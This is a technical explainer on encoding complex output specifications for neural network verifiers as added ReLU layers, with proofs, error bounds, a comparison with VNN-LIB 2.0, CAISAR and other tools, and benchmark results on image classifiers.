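Afzal and colleagues illustrate the rules with η = 0.2 and the violation formula

(y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0) or (y₁ − y₃ ≤ 0 and y₃ ≤ 2).

The "and"s have two parts each, so their b is 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3. The "or" has b = 0.4. After simplification, the layers compute:

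```
layer 1:   v₁ = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ + 0.1) + ReLU(y₂ + 0.1)
           v₂ = ReLU(y₁ − y₃ + 0.1) + ReLU(y₃ − 1.9)
layer 2:   output = ReLU(0.4 − v₁) + ReLU(0.4 − v₂)
```

An output of 0.2 or more counts as a violation. In the table, "false by 0.05" means that the formula would become true if every atom LE ≤ 0 were loosened to LE ≤ 0.05, and that no smaller loosening would be enough.

| (y₁, y₂, y₃) | v₁ | v₂ | Output | Violation formula | Verifier's view |
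|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | true | violation |
| (0, 0, −1) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | true | violation |
| (1.05, −1, 0) | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.25 | false by 0.05 | violation |
| (1.15, −1, 0) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.15 | false by 0.15 | no violation |
| (1.2, −1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | false by 0.2 | violation |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0 | false by 2 | no violation |

At (0, 0, −1), both atoms in the first bracket are only just true and the second bracket is clearly false. The output is exactly 0.2, so the check would have missed this violation with a lower b for the "or".

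At (1.05, −1, 0), the formula is false because y₁ + y₂ is 0.05, but the output is still 0.25, so this input is a spurious counterexample. The output also doesn't reliably measure how far the formula is from being true. The verifier correctly rejects the input that misses by 0.15 but accepts (1.2, −1, 1), which misses by 0.2. At that second input, both brackets fail narrowly, and the "or" adds their contributions of 0.1 each.

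### Why a proof carries over

Soundness is proved by induction on the depth of the formula. An atom's value is on the correct side of η exactly when the atom is true. If every formula up to a certain depth has a value on the correct side of η whenever it is true, the calculation that produced the constants b shows that the same holds for formulas one level deeper. It therefore holds for formulas of any depth.

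Every real violation therefore passes the test on the final output. If the verifier proves that no input in the ε-ball passes, the ball contains no violation and the original condition holds. Replacing softmax is also sound, so for conditions on confidence, a proof after both the replacement and the compilation still proves the original condition.

The induction proves only that a true formula always passes the test. A false formula may also pass, as in the table.

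Strict inequalities need little extra care. If the output condition contains "≥", its negation contains strict atoms of the form LE < 0. A true strict atom also satisfies LE ≤ 0, so the same layers and test remain sound. Afzal and colleagues also work out when the test can be strict. A true "and" with at least one strict part has a value strictly below η, and a true "or" whose parts are all strict has a value strictly above η. Using a strict test matters only if the output is exactly η.

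### How many neurons it takes

Each part of each bracket needs one ReLU, so the number of new neurons is linear in the length of the formula. The number of new layers is at most the formula's depth. The atoms need no extra layer, because they are linear expressions that the engineer can merge into the weights of the first new ReLUs.

Relaxed top-5 robustness with ten classes has five brackets with 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 atoms, 95 in total. The sum encoding uses 100 ReLUs, 95 in the first layer and 5 in the second. Compiling the same formula literally with maximum and minimum takes 94 comparisons in eight layers. The sum encoding also needs no skip connections here, because the second layer uses only the outputs of the first.

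An atom that stands next to a bracket is an exception. For example, the violation formula for smoothness is an "or" of one "and" bracket and several single atoms, which can't be combined with the bracket until it has been computed. The engineer can write each of these atoms as an "and" with one part, which adds one ReLU per atom. With ten classes, smoothness then has 18 atoms and takes 28 ReLUs.

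For relaxed robustness with m classes, the layers need m(m − 1) ReLUs, which is 90 for ten classes but 999,000 for a thousand.

The number of ReLUs is a sensible measure of how hard a query is to solve, because Sälzer and Lange prove that a query with a conjunction of linear constraints takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

### What the layers do to bounds and attacks

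Sums of ReLUs can be kinder to bound propagation than a tree of maxima and minima. Take the earlier example in which y₁ − y₂ and y₁ − y₃ both lie between 0.2 and 2.2 throughout the ball. A minimum built from a ReLU gave the useless lower bound of −0.8. In the sum encoding, the violation formula "y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0 or y₁ − y₃ ≤ 0" becomes

ReLU(η − (y₁ − y₂)) + ReLU(η − (y₁ − y₃)).

With η = 10⁻⁴, the value Afzal and colleagues use in their experiments, both ReLU inputs are always negative, so the verifier immediately fixes both outputs at zero and completes the proof without a split.

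Gradient attacks work less well. Suppose we encode relaxed robustness at 80% for the 30 sign. At the seed, "50" would need a lead of 1.386 over "30" but is 1 behind, so the first atom in its bracket is false by 2.386. The value v of this bracket is then far above 2η, so ReLU(2η − v) is zero, and the same holds for the brackets for "80" and "stop". The final output is zero at the seed and stays zero if the pixels change slightly, so its gradient is zero and PGD applied to it does not move.

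The output rises above zero only when some bracket is within about 2η of being true, so PGD run on the final output alone needs a random starting point in or next to a violation. CNF formulas have the same problem, because an "or" outputs zero whenever all its atoms are false by η or more. Afzal and colleagues count access to PGD among the advantages of their layers, but for formulas that mix "and" with "or", this encoding removes the slope that PGD follows. The score computed with maximum and minimum keeps that slope, which at the seed leads PGD to raise y₂ − y₁. With this encoding, a verifier can still find counterexamples in other ways, for instance while splitting on ReLUs.

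### How far a counterexample can miss

In two-level formulas, every spurious counterexample is a near miss. For DNF, the three-step argument starts with an "or" of k brackets, each an "and" of l atoms, and assumes that the final output is at least η.

1. At least one of the k terms in the final sum is η/k or more, so its bracket has v ≤ 2η − η/k.
2. The value v is a sum of terms ReLU(LE + η/l), none of which can be larger than v.
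3. Every atom in that bracket therefore satisfies LE + η/l ≤ 2η − η/k, which gives LE ≤ (2 − 1/k − 1/l)η.

The reported input therefore satisfies the formula once every atom LE ≤ 0 is loosened to LE ≤ 2η. Afzal and colleagues prove this bound for DNF. In the worked example, k and l are both 2, so the limit is exactly η = 0.2, and the input (1.2, −1, 1) reaches it.

Afzal and colleagues state that a similar theorem holds for CNF but do not prove it. The calculation gives a slightly better result than for DNF. Let the formula be an "and" of k brackets, each an "or" of l atoms, with a final output of at most η. No bracket's term can then exceed η, so each bracket has v ≥ η(1 + 1/k) − η = η/k. At least one of the l terms ReLU(η − LE) in each bracket is therefore at least η/(kl). The corresponding atom has LE ≤ (1 − 1/(kl))η, so the formula becomes true if we loosen the atoms by η.

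With η = 10⁻⁴, these errors are tiny compared with the error from replacing softmax. For relaxed robustness at 80% with four classes, the guaranteed confidence of a reported mistake is 57.1%, and an additional error of up to 2η in the lead lowers it by only about 0.005 percentage points.

The bound is in the same units as the atoms, so if the engineer multiplies an atom by ten, the permitted error in the logits shrinks to a tenth. Dividing η by ten for that atom would have the same effect.

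### Three levels can break the bound

The bound can fail completely if an "or" lies inside an "and" that lies inside another "or". Consider the violation formula

(P₁ and F₁) or (P₂ and F₂) or (P₃ and F₃),

where each letter stands for an "or" of two atoms. Suppose that at some input P₁, P₂ and P₃ are true and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are false. Every bracket is false, so the whole formula is false and the input is not a violation. Suppose also that the true "or"s each contain an atom that is true by at least η/2, and that all atoms in the false ones are false by at least η. The rules then give:

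```
each F:          ReLU(η − LE) + ReLU(η − LE′)        = 0
each P:          at least 1.5η
each "and":      ReLU(1.5η − P) + ReLU(1.5η − 0)     = 1.5η
final output:    3 · ReLU(2η − 1.5η)                 = 1.5η
```

The output is above η, so the verifier reports a violation. Lowering η does not help, because the output shrinks with it. With η = 10⁻⁴ and false atoms that miss by 1,000, the output is 0.00015, which is still above η.

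The fault arises because a false "or" has value 0 whether its atoms miss by η or by 1,000. An "and" with one such part can exceed its own threshold of η by only η/2, and it then contributes that η/2 to the outer "or". Three such contributions are enough to pass the test.

The same thing can happen with other numbers of brackets. If each of K brackets is an "and" of L "or"s, and exactly one "or" in each bracket is clearly false, the output is K(1 − 1/L)η. With two brackets of two "or"s each, this already equals η, which counts as a violation. The earlier proof breaks down at the same point. Extended one level down, it shows only that each inner "or" is at least (1/K + 1/L − 1)η. When K and L are at least 2, this bound is zero or negative, so it adds nothing to the fact that a sum of ReLUs is never negative.

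A "proved" verdict remains reliable at any depth, since the soundness argument does not use the error bound. But a reported violation of a formula like this one may be far from any real violation. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Afzal and colleagues claim a bounded approximation error for the technique as a whole, but their theorem covers only DNF. They added the remark about CNF because all their own conditions are in either DNF or CNF.

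### Which conditions are safe

None of the conditions described so far contains the dangerous pattern:

| Condition | Form of the violation formula | A reported input misses by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, top-k and strong robustness | a single "or" | η |
| Relaxed robustness, smoothness, permitted set | DNF | 2η |
| Relaxed top-K and affinity robustness | CNF | η |

Some three-level formulas are safe too. Suppose the designers require relaxed top-2 robustness except on inputs where the top class has less than 80% confidence. A violation must then break relaxed top-2 robustness and have a top class with at least 80% confidence. The formula is an "and" of "or"s, one of which contains "and"s of atoms. Because an atom's value keeps growing the further it is from being satisfied, these innermost "and"s don't cut anything off at zero too early. Repeating the steps above for this order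 of connectives gives a bound below 2η.

Relaxed top-K robustness combined with smoothness is also safe. The violation formula is then an "or" of brackets, only one of which is an "and" of "or"s. When one of the "or"s in that bracket is clearly false, the bracket contributes at most (1 − 1/K)η, so it cannot reach η alone. The smoothness part would have to supply the rest, and it contributes only if smoothness is within 2η of being violated.

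With two or more such brackets, the verifier can report a false violation. Suppose a network has two separate sets of outputs, one for the type of sign and one for the weather, and the designers require relaxed top-3 robustness of both. At some input, the first and second classes have swapped places in each set, and so have the third and fourth. Each set still has its original top two, so both conditions hold with k = 2. But each bracket has exactly one clearly false "or" out of three, so the output is 2 · (2/3)η = 1.33η and the verifier reports a violation.

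### Repairing deeper formulas

One way to restore the error bounds is to rewrite the formula in DNF or CNF before compiling it. For the example with P₁ to F₃, the original layers have 21 ReLUs. DNF gives twelve brackets of two atoms each and takes 36 ReLUs, while CNF gives eight brackets of six atoms each and takes 56. These numbers are manageable, but some longer formulas would need too many ReLUs.

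Using maximum and minimum avoids the problem without rewriting the formula. The scores keep their sign and size from level to level, so a clearly false "or" still has a clearly negative score. The example's twelve atoms take eleven comparisons, and the result is exact.

Another option is to keep the sums and change the constants. This version sets b to η for both connectives, gives an atom the value LE inside an "or" and η − LE inside an "and", and compares the final output with η/2. A true "and" then outputs exactly 0 and a true "or" outputs at least η, so proofs remain sound. We call a formula clearly false if it stays false even when every atom LE ≤ 0 is loosened to LE < η. A clearly false "or" outputs 0 because each of its parts has a value of at least η. A clearly false "and" outputs at least η because one of its parts has a value of 0 or less.

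These two facts hold at every level, so the final output is on the correct side of η/2 unless the formula is within η of being true. In the example, each "and" now outputs η, the final output is 0, and the false alarm disappears. The number of ReLUs does not change. Afzal and colleagues do not consider this variant, and their experiments use the original constants.

Changing the constants does not restore the gradient, because the output is still flat wherever the formula is clearly false. For a formula with three or more levels, maximum and minimum are therefore better if the verifier relies on PGD to find counterexamples. The sums are more attractive if the verifier cannot handle skip connections or if a deep tree of comparisons loosens its bounds too much.

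## Alternatives to added layers: direct constraints, several queries, and specification languages

Adding layers changes the network but not the verifier. An engineer can also keep the network as it is and either give the whole violation formula to a constraint solver or split it into queries simple enough for any verifier. Several tools automate part of this work. The best choice depends on the formula's structure and on what input the verifier accepts.

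### Stating the formula directly

Marabou handles an "or" in the violation formula much as it handles a ReLU, by trying the cases. Take the formula for the designers who accept "50" for a 30 sign:

(y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₂) or (y₄ ≥ y₁ and y₄ ≥ y₂).

The solver adds the two inequalities of the first bracket to its linear constraints and looks for a solution. If there is none, it backtracks and tries the second bracket. The condition holds if both attempts fail. This method doesn't require choosing a margin η, and any counterexample it finds is real, apart from rounding errors.

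A formula in CNF needs no rewriting either. With ten classes, the violation formula for relaxed top-2 robustness has one bracket of 9 atoms and one of 16, and it is true if at least one atom in each bracket is true. The solver can test an atom from the first bracket before trying any from the second. If that atom is false throughout the ε-ball, that one test rules out all 16 combinations that contain it. In the worst case, the solver still has to check every combination.

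Direct constraints can also go beyond the grammar of Afzal and colleagues. The pixels are variables in the same system, so a formula can compare them with the logits, as Lipschitz robustness requires. The logit for "30" is 4 at the seed, so under the ℓ∞ norm it violates the limit L if

y₁ − 4 > L·|xⱼ − x*ⱼ| for every pixel j, or 4 − y₁ > L·|xⱼ − x*ⱼ| for every pixel j.

Each comparison with an absolute value is an "and" of two linear inequalities, so the whole formula is linear. The grammar does have confidence constraints, but these must first be replaced by lead tests.

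Direct constraints make the check depend on one solver, and they are not necessarily faster even with that solver. Marabou did better with added layers than with direct constraints in the tests by Afzal and colleagues.

### One query for each bracket

If the violation formula is in DNF, the engineer can write a separate query for each disjunct. The original condition holds if the verifier proves that no input satisfies any of the disjuncts, and an input that satisfies one of them is a counterexample to the condition. The queries can run in parallel. Relaxed robustness takes 9 queries for 10 classes and 999 for 1,000.

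A CNF formula must first be multiplied out by choosing one atom from each bracket in every possible way. For relaxed top-K robustness with ten classes, the bracket for each k has k(10 − k) atoms, and the number of combinations is the product of these sizes.

| K | Atoms in the bracket for k = K | DNF brackets, multiplied out | DNF brackets after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
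| 2 | 16 | 144 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 3,024 | 14 |
| 4 | 24 | 72,576 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 1,814,400 | 40 |

At one second per query, checking relaxed top-5 robustness for one photograph would take 21 days, but the last column shows that nearly all of these queries are unnecessary.

Here, yᵢ is the score of the class ranked i-th at the seed. The atom y₇ ≥ y₁ means that the seventh class scores at least as high as the first, which breaks the top-k set for every k from 1 to 6. This atom alone violates relaxed top-5 robustness, so any longer bracket that contains it is redundant. Other brackets are redundant by transitivity. For example, y₂ ≥ y₁ and y₇ ≥ y₂ together imply y₇ ≥ y₁.

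For K = 3, two kinds of bracket remain, "yᵢ ≥ y₁" and "y₃ ≥ y₁ and yᵢ ≥ y₂", where i is any of the seven classes ranked fourth or lower, so there are 14 brackets in total. By the same reasoning, (m − K)·2ᴷ⁻² brackets remain for m classes and K of at least 2. With a thousand classes and K = 5, there are still 7,960 queries to run for one seed.

Converting a formula to DNF can make it exponentially longer, which is why Afzal and colleagues object to DNF. They give the top-k conditions as examples of formulas that are not in DNF, but these conditions have a short DNF. An automatic converter may miss it, because finding it requires using the fact that the atoms are inequalities that chain together. A converter that treats the atoms as unrelated symbols will keep many redundant brackets.

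They also object that a verifier cannot reuse results from one bracket on the next, and that its code may need changes to handle the brackets. Separate runs do repeat the analysis of the original network. A verifier that reads all the brackets from one file could avoid this, because the ranges of the hidden neurons over the ε-ball do not depend on the output condition.

For relaxed top-K robustness, the full formula is needed only if the separate top-k queries for each k up to K all fail.

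### What current verifiers accept

An engineer may not have to split a DNF formula, depending on the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the rules of the 2026 competition require specifications to be "or"s of "and"s for both inputs and outputs. The violation formulas for relaxed robustness, smoothness and permitted sets all have this form, so each fits into one file without added layers.

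The rules are weaker evidence about speed. Many of the benchmarks have simple output conditions, such as a single inequality or the usual "or" for robustness, so a verifier can do well without being good at large DNF formulas. The rules also do not guarantee support for CNF or deeper nesting. The proposal for one benchmark, SoundnessBench, describes its specifications as "conjunctions of clauses", which would normally mean CNF, but "clause" may mean a single inequality here.

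αβ-CROWN entered every benchmark. Afzal and colleagues write that it has no interface for expressing complex properties directly, and they therefore tested it only with added layers. Given the competition's rules, that now looks too strong for formulas in DNF. It also means that their experiments cannot show whether αβ-CROWN works better with added layers or with the same condition as a DNF file.

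*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the verifier for control systems, describes the task as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F can be any combination of functions the verifier supports. According to Ladner and colleagues, these include ReLU and max-pooling. The score built from maximum and minimum is one such F, so adding layers to compute it is close to how αβ-CROWN's developers state problems.

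Some of the competition's benchmarks use added layers too. LinearizeNN checks that a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear function of its input. Its proposers found that VNN-LIB could not express this relation between outputs and inputs, so they added a skip connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the physical constraints contain sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the proposers put the calculation of these constraints into the network. Added layers can therefore express nonlinear conditions, as long as the verifier supports the functions involved.

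Agate, a new entrant by David Shriver, automates this approach by merging the network and the specification into one model and searching that model for a counterexample. It came last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it could not yet read strict inequalities. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence about how well merging works.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in May 2026, has a formal grammar in which "and" and "or" can be nested to any depth. A file begins with its version number and then declares the network. For the designers who accept "50", the rest would look roughly like this:

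```
(declare-network signs
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,4]))

; input condition, one line for each pixel value
(assert (and (>= X[0,0,0,0] 0.44) (<= X[0,0,0,0] 0.56)))
...
; violation formula
(assert (or (and (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,1]))
            (and (>= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]))))
```

The declaration fixes the type and shape of each input and output but does not name an ONNX file. An engineer can retrain or re-export the classifier and reuse the query if the shapes stay the same. If a formula refers to a pixel that does not exist or mixes two number types, a type checker can reject it before the verifier starts.

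In the new version, a single query can also refer to hidden values inside a network, to several inputs and outputs, and to several networks. Users can mark two declarations as the same network so that the verifier can reuse its bounds. Most verifiers calculate as if the network used real numbers, although it runs in floating-point arithmetic. The new version lets users who accept this difference declare the type "real", which makes the assumption visible in the file.

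Compared with the grammar of Afzal and colleagues, VNN-LIB 2.0 adds inputs, hidden values, other networks and products of variables. It has no exponential function, so it cannot express confidence as a formula over the logits. But an engineer can export the classifier with its softmax attached, which makes the confidences ordinary outputs. The violation formula for relaxed robustness at 80% then shrinks to

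Y[0,1] ≥ 0.8 or Y[0,2] ≥ 0.8 or Y[0,3] ≥ 0.8.

This states the condition exactly and replaces the nine atoms of the lead test with three. The verifier now has to do the difficult part, which is bounding the softmax. PyRAT's developers list softmax among its supported functions. If a condition also needs the logits, the file can declare them as hidden values.

Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading verifiers, which they don't name, have promised to support the new version. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions, and four others came only in version 2.0. αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, n2v and SuperSimple entered every benchmark, including those four, and CORA entered two of the four. PyRAT's developers say they added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties. SobolBox still reads version 1.0.

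A tool that enters a benchmark may not solve it, and Ladner and colleagues note that tools fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they did not support. Support is likely to remain uneven for a while. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows for this by defining a standard command that reports what a verifier supports, for example that it accepts only one network. An engineer should check this before relying on a nested formula. The competition's organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

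### Tools that write the queries

Roy and colleagues see VNN-LIB as a common target for higher-level tools, and cite DNNV, Vehicle and CAISAR as examples.

DNNV, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), is the oldest of the three. The engineer writes a property in a small language embedded in Python, and DNNV translates it for the chosen verifier. According to Afzal and colleagues, DNNV replaces network operations that the verifier does not support and splits the property into smaller ones for the verifier to check separately. It also encodes an "and" of atoms in added layers, as their own method does. Afzal and colleagues add a way to join "and" and "or" in one network, and a treatment of confidence.

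Vehicle, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses the "embedding gap" between the units engineers think in, such as metres or degrees, and the rescaled numbers a network usually works with. Engineers write the specification in the original units, and a compiler turns it into one or more queries. The same specification can also serve as a training objective or as an assumption in a proof about the larger system. Unlike the grammar, Vehicle can express the calculations around a network and properties that are not tied to one seed. Confidence constraints still have to be made linear before they reach a solver such as Marabou.

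CAISAR also starts from a high-level language, WhyML. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAISAR can load a dataset and check a property for every example in it, whereas the grammar needs a new formula for each seed. A specification can also do arithmetic on inputs and outputs or feed one network's output into another. Unlike the grammar, CAISAR cannot yet express conditions on confidence, which its team lists as future work.

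Alberti and colleagues write that VNN-LIB permits only "and"s of linear constraints, though the competition's rules allow more. This difference does not affect their method, because it mainly deals with arithmetic. CAISAR edits the network's graph of operations to include calculations that VNN-LIB cannot express. It leaves out conditional operations because few verifiers support them. Afzal and colleagues instead move the "and"s and "or"s into the network.

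### A CAISAR proof step by step

One of CAISAR's test cases is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The property to be checked concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. The property is stated in unnormalised values, but the network takes normalised inputs and produces a normalised score.

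1. The engineer writes the property in the original units, together with the conversions. Each input has a mean subtracted and is then divided by a range. The network's score is multiplied by about 373.95, and about 7.52 is added.
2. CAISAR loads the network and evaluates everything that is already fixed. Because the input always has five entries, it can treat an operation on the whole vector as five operations on single numbers.
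3. It looks for calculations that VNN-LIB cannot express. Here these are the conversions before and after the network.
4. It turns each of them into a node in the network's graph. A "Concat" node joins the five converted inputs so that the original first layer can read them.
5. It deletes the conversions from the formula, which now contains only limits on the original inputs and one inequality on the output.
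6. It writes the new network and the query to files, runs the chosen verifier and collects the answer.

Without CAISAR, the engineer would convert the limits by hand. The limit of 1,500 would become (1,500 − 7.52)/373.95, or about 3.991, and someone reading the file could hardly tell whether that number was right.

PyRAT proved the normalised form of this property in 8 seconds and took 11 seconds on the edited network. The verifier nnenum took 4 seconds for each. Marabou's Python version proved the normalised form in 5 seconds but timed out on the edited network.

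The results for all ten properties that Alberti and colleagues tried were worse. PyRAT proved six in normalised form but only two on the edited networks, and timed out on the rest. nnenum crashed on three edited networks because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to four properties that should hold, one of them even in normalised form. Rounding may explain that one, and the team reported the discrepancy to Marabou's developers.

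In theory, the edited problems are equivalent to the originals, so these failures come from the software. Alberti and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to the many nodes that handle single numbers, since verifiers are built for large arrays. In this example, the engineer could avoid those nodes because the conversions are linear and can be merged into the weights of the first and last layers. The tests also show an advantage of CAISAR, since running several verifiers on one specification exposed the false counterexamples.

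### Requirements in plain English

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets users write requirements in ordinary language. In one example, the user asks whether a prediction can change if "the purple thorn in the bottom is noisier". A language model extracts the object and the operation from this sentence, and an object detector finds the object in the image. After the user approves the region, the program writes a query in which only the pixels of that region may change, and an existing verifier checks the query.

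They tested this on photographs of birds and on a table of credit applicants, and judged the results by hand. For the bird photographs, the language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of requests and the right operation in 95% to 98%. Finding the object in the image was much harder. The best single setting located it in 55% of cases. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases, but to benefit from this a user must recognise which one. For the credit data, each feature has a fixed place in the table, and the program always found it.

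The user's approval is therefore essential, because if the detector marks the wrong part of the image, the verifier may still return a valid proof, but of a different requirement.

In the examples from Elboher and colleagues, the output condition is always that the class stays the same. Their program makes the input condition richer, and the grammar of Afzal and colleagues does the same for the output condition. A query states the two conditions separately, so the program and the grammar can be combined. For example, an engineer could use the program to find a sticker on a traffic sign and then require the classifier to output "30" or "50" whatever the sticker looks like.

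### Choosing a route

The ordinary query is enough for a plain "or", such as standard or top-k robustness. A single VNN-LIB file is the simplest choice for a DNF formula with a manageable number of brackets, and separate queries are a safe fallback if the verifier handles the file badly. Added layers are most useful when the formula is deeply nested, its DNF is too long, or the verifier accepts only simple output conditions. Marabou is worth considering for small networks, particularly if the condition also involves the inputs.

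The table compares the routes for conditions whose confidence constraints have already been replaced by linear tests. "Exact" leaves rounding errors aside.

| Route | What it can express | Exactness | Queries per seed | Dependence on one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct constraints | nested linear conditions on logits and pixels | exact | 1 | tied to a solver such as Marabou |
| One query per DNF bracket | linear conditions on logits | exact | one per bracket | low |
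| DNF in one VNN-LIB file | linear conditions on logits | exact | 1 | low among competition verifiers |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | nested conditions, also on inputs, hidden values and several networks | exact | 1 | varies with the features used |
| CAISAR | arithmetic around one or more networks | exact on paper, but some verdicts changed in tests | one or more | works with several verifiers, if they support the added nodes |
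| Plain-English front end | input regions described in words, with the class unchanged | depends on finding the right region | 1 | any suitable verifier, plus a language model and detector |
| Added layers with maximum and minimum | nested linear conditions on logits | exact | 1 | low |
| Added layers with sums of ReLUs | nested linear conditions on logits | proofs are sound, counterexamples may be spurious | 1 | low |

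## Running the verifier on the extended network: what experiments show

The soundness proofs guarantee that a "proved" verdict on the extended network is correct, but the verifier may still time out before reaching a verdict. Afzal and colleagues measured how often it finishes in time on networks from four editions of the verification competition.

### From formula to verdict

Suppose an engineer wants to check relaxed robustness at 80% for the 30 sign with the sum encoding. The work takes six steps:

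1. Run the network once on the seed to get its class and, for other conditions, its ranking or confidence.
2. Write the violation formula, choose η and build the layers.
3. Attach the layers to the logits and export everything as one ONNX file. If the original file ends in a softmax, the layers must replace it.
4. Run the seed and some random inputs through the new file, and compare each output with the formula's value at the same logits.
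5. Copy the input lines of the old VNN-LIB file and put one line about the new output in place of the violation formula.
6. Run the verifier.

The new line for relaxed robustness, whose violation formula is in DNF, is

```
(assert (>= Y0 0.0001))
```

For a formula in CNF, the line is `(assert (<= Y0 0.0001))`. In both cases "unsat" means that the original condition holds.

Afzal and colleagues advise making η as small as possible, but no smaller than the verifier's numerical precision. The smallest usable η also depends on the size of the logits. Single-precision numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are about 0.00012 apart, so they can't represent a difference of 0.0001 between logits that large.

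The layers for relaxed robustness depend only on the seed's class and the threshold, so many seeds can share one extended network. The layers for smoothness depend on the seed's exact confidence, so nearly every seed needs a new network file.

### The benchmarks

Afzal and colleagues set η to 0.0001 throughout and used four collections of images.

| Images | Networks | Non-linear units | Largest pixel change | Queries |
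|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3 | 512 to 1,536 | 0.03 or 0.05 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8 | 3,170 to 62,460 | 1/255 to 16/255 | 305 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | 3 | sign functions instead of ReLUs | 1/255 to 15/255 | 45 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1 | 13.16 million | varies | 18 |

The ImageNet network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The eight CIFAR-10 networks had been trained against adversarial attacks, which usually makes robustness easier to prove.

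The last column adds up to 458 queries, so the paper's total of 8,870 benchmarks must include each query about 19 times on average, with different conditions and thresholds. This tests the conditions thoroughly, but on only 15 networks.

### How much of the gain comes from the layers

Afzal and colleagues compared added layers with direct constraints by checking the MNIST networks in three ways. They ran Marabou with each condition stated directly through its Python interface, Marabou on the extended networks, and αβ-CROWN on the extended networks. All three used the same processor, without a graphics card. They left out the larger networks because Marabou ran out of memory on many of them.

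Marabou did better with the added layers than with direct constraints, and αβ-CROWN with the added layers did best. In the first version of the paper, Afzal and colleagues report that αβ-CROWN had almost no timeouts on strong robustness and smoothness.

Only the two Marabou runs isolate the effect of the encoding, because they use the same verifier. The further gain from switching to αβ-CROWN comes from a stronger verifier. An engineer can credit the layers with making that switch possible when αβ-CROWN rejects the original formula. For formulas it accepts, the experiments include no αβ-CROWN run without the layers for comparison.

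It is unclear why Marabou gained. Perhaps it computes ranges through the new ReLUs as it does through any others, but gets little information from a direct "or" until it tries the cases one by one. The baseline was the group's own direct encoding. The paper claims to outperform encodings from the literature, including that of Athavale and colleagues, but it did not test against their 35-segment approximation of the sigmoid.

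The experiments leave out several other natural competitors: the exact score built from maximum and minimum, separate queries for the brackets of a DNF formula, and simplified versions of the formulas. The paper names PyRAT as a verifier the encoding makes available, but the reported runs use only Marabou and αβ-CROWN.

### Results on confidence

For relaxed robustness, Afzal and colleagues tried thresholds of 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and counted standard robustness as a threshold of 0%. Across the combined datasets, a higher threshold led to more proofs, fewer violations and fewer timeouts. The first two changes follow from the definition, since fewer mistakes count as violations at a higher threshold, but the drop in timeouts shows that added layers need not make a query harder. With ten classes this encoding adds 90 ReLUs, yet αβ-CROWN settled most of the queries by bounding alone.

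A likely reason is that a much simpler fact is often enough for the proof. A violation at 80% needs some wrong class to lead every other class, including the seed's class, by at least 1.386. If the verifier can show that no class ever leads the seed's class by that much, every bracket is false. This check uses the same nine differences as standard robustness, but with slack of 1.386 on each, or 2.944 at 95%.

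The traffic-sign networks did not benefit. At every threshold, including an extra one at 98%, αβ-CROWN found violations for 42 of the 45 queries, timed out on three and proved none. With 43 classes, the lead test at 98% guarantees only that a reported mistake has at least 53.8% confidence, but the two mistakes described earlier, at 99.99% and 98.19%, suggest that the problem is real. Strong robustness gave the same results, except that one timeout became a violation at the 40% threshold.

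On ImageNet, each query covered only one fixed wrong class. For standard robustness, αβ-CROWN proved 6 of the 18 queries, found 1 violation and timed out on 11. The violation was an image of a carpenter's kit, recognised with 94.0% confidence, that the network classified as an abacus with 38.23% confidence after a perturbation of 0.00001. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, this was no longer a counterexample, but the verifier timed out. At 90% and 95%, it found a proof. The other 11 queries timed out at every threshold. Many of these queries also exceeded the GPU's 32 GB of memory and had to run on a CPU. The method runs on a network with 138 million parameters, but the richer condition led to only one additional proof on these queries.

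The MNIST results are harder to interpret because the networks' confidence is low. The digits the paper shows have confidences of about 23%, and every seed is below 57%. Softmax gives 23.2% to a class whose logit is 1 when the other nine logits are 0, since e/(e + 9) = 0.232. This suggests that the networks learned to output values near 1 and 0, so that 23% is about as confident as they get.

If so, the thresholds mean something different here. A wrong class can hardly lead by 1.386 when the logits lie roughly between 0 and 1, which would explain why timeouts on MNIST disappear at high thresholds. A mistake reported at 60% requires a lead of only 0.405, and its true confidence would probably be far below 60%.

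The scale also affects the smoothness results. Afzal and colleagues report that almost 99% of the MNIST and GTSRB queries fail the smoothness condition, and they call these networks highly unsmooth. That conclusion does not follow for MNIST. Even with a tolerance of 40 percentage points, the encoded condition for a seed with 23.2% confidence requires a lead below 0.541. The seed's logits of 1 and 0 give a lead of 1, so the condition fails before any pixel changes.

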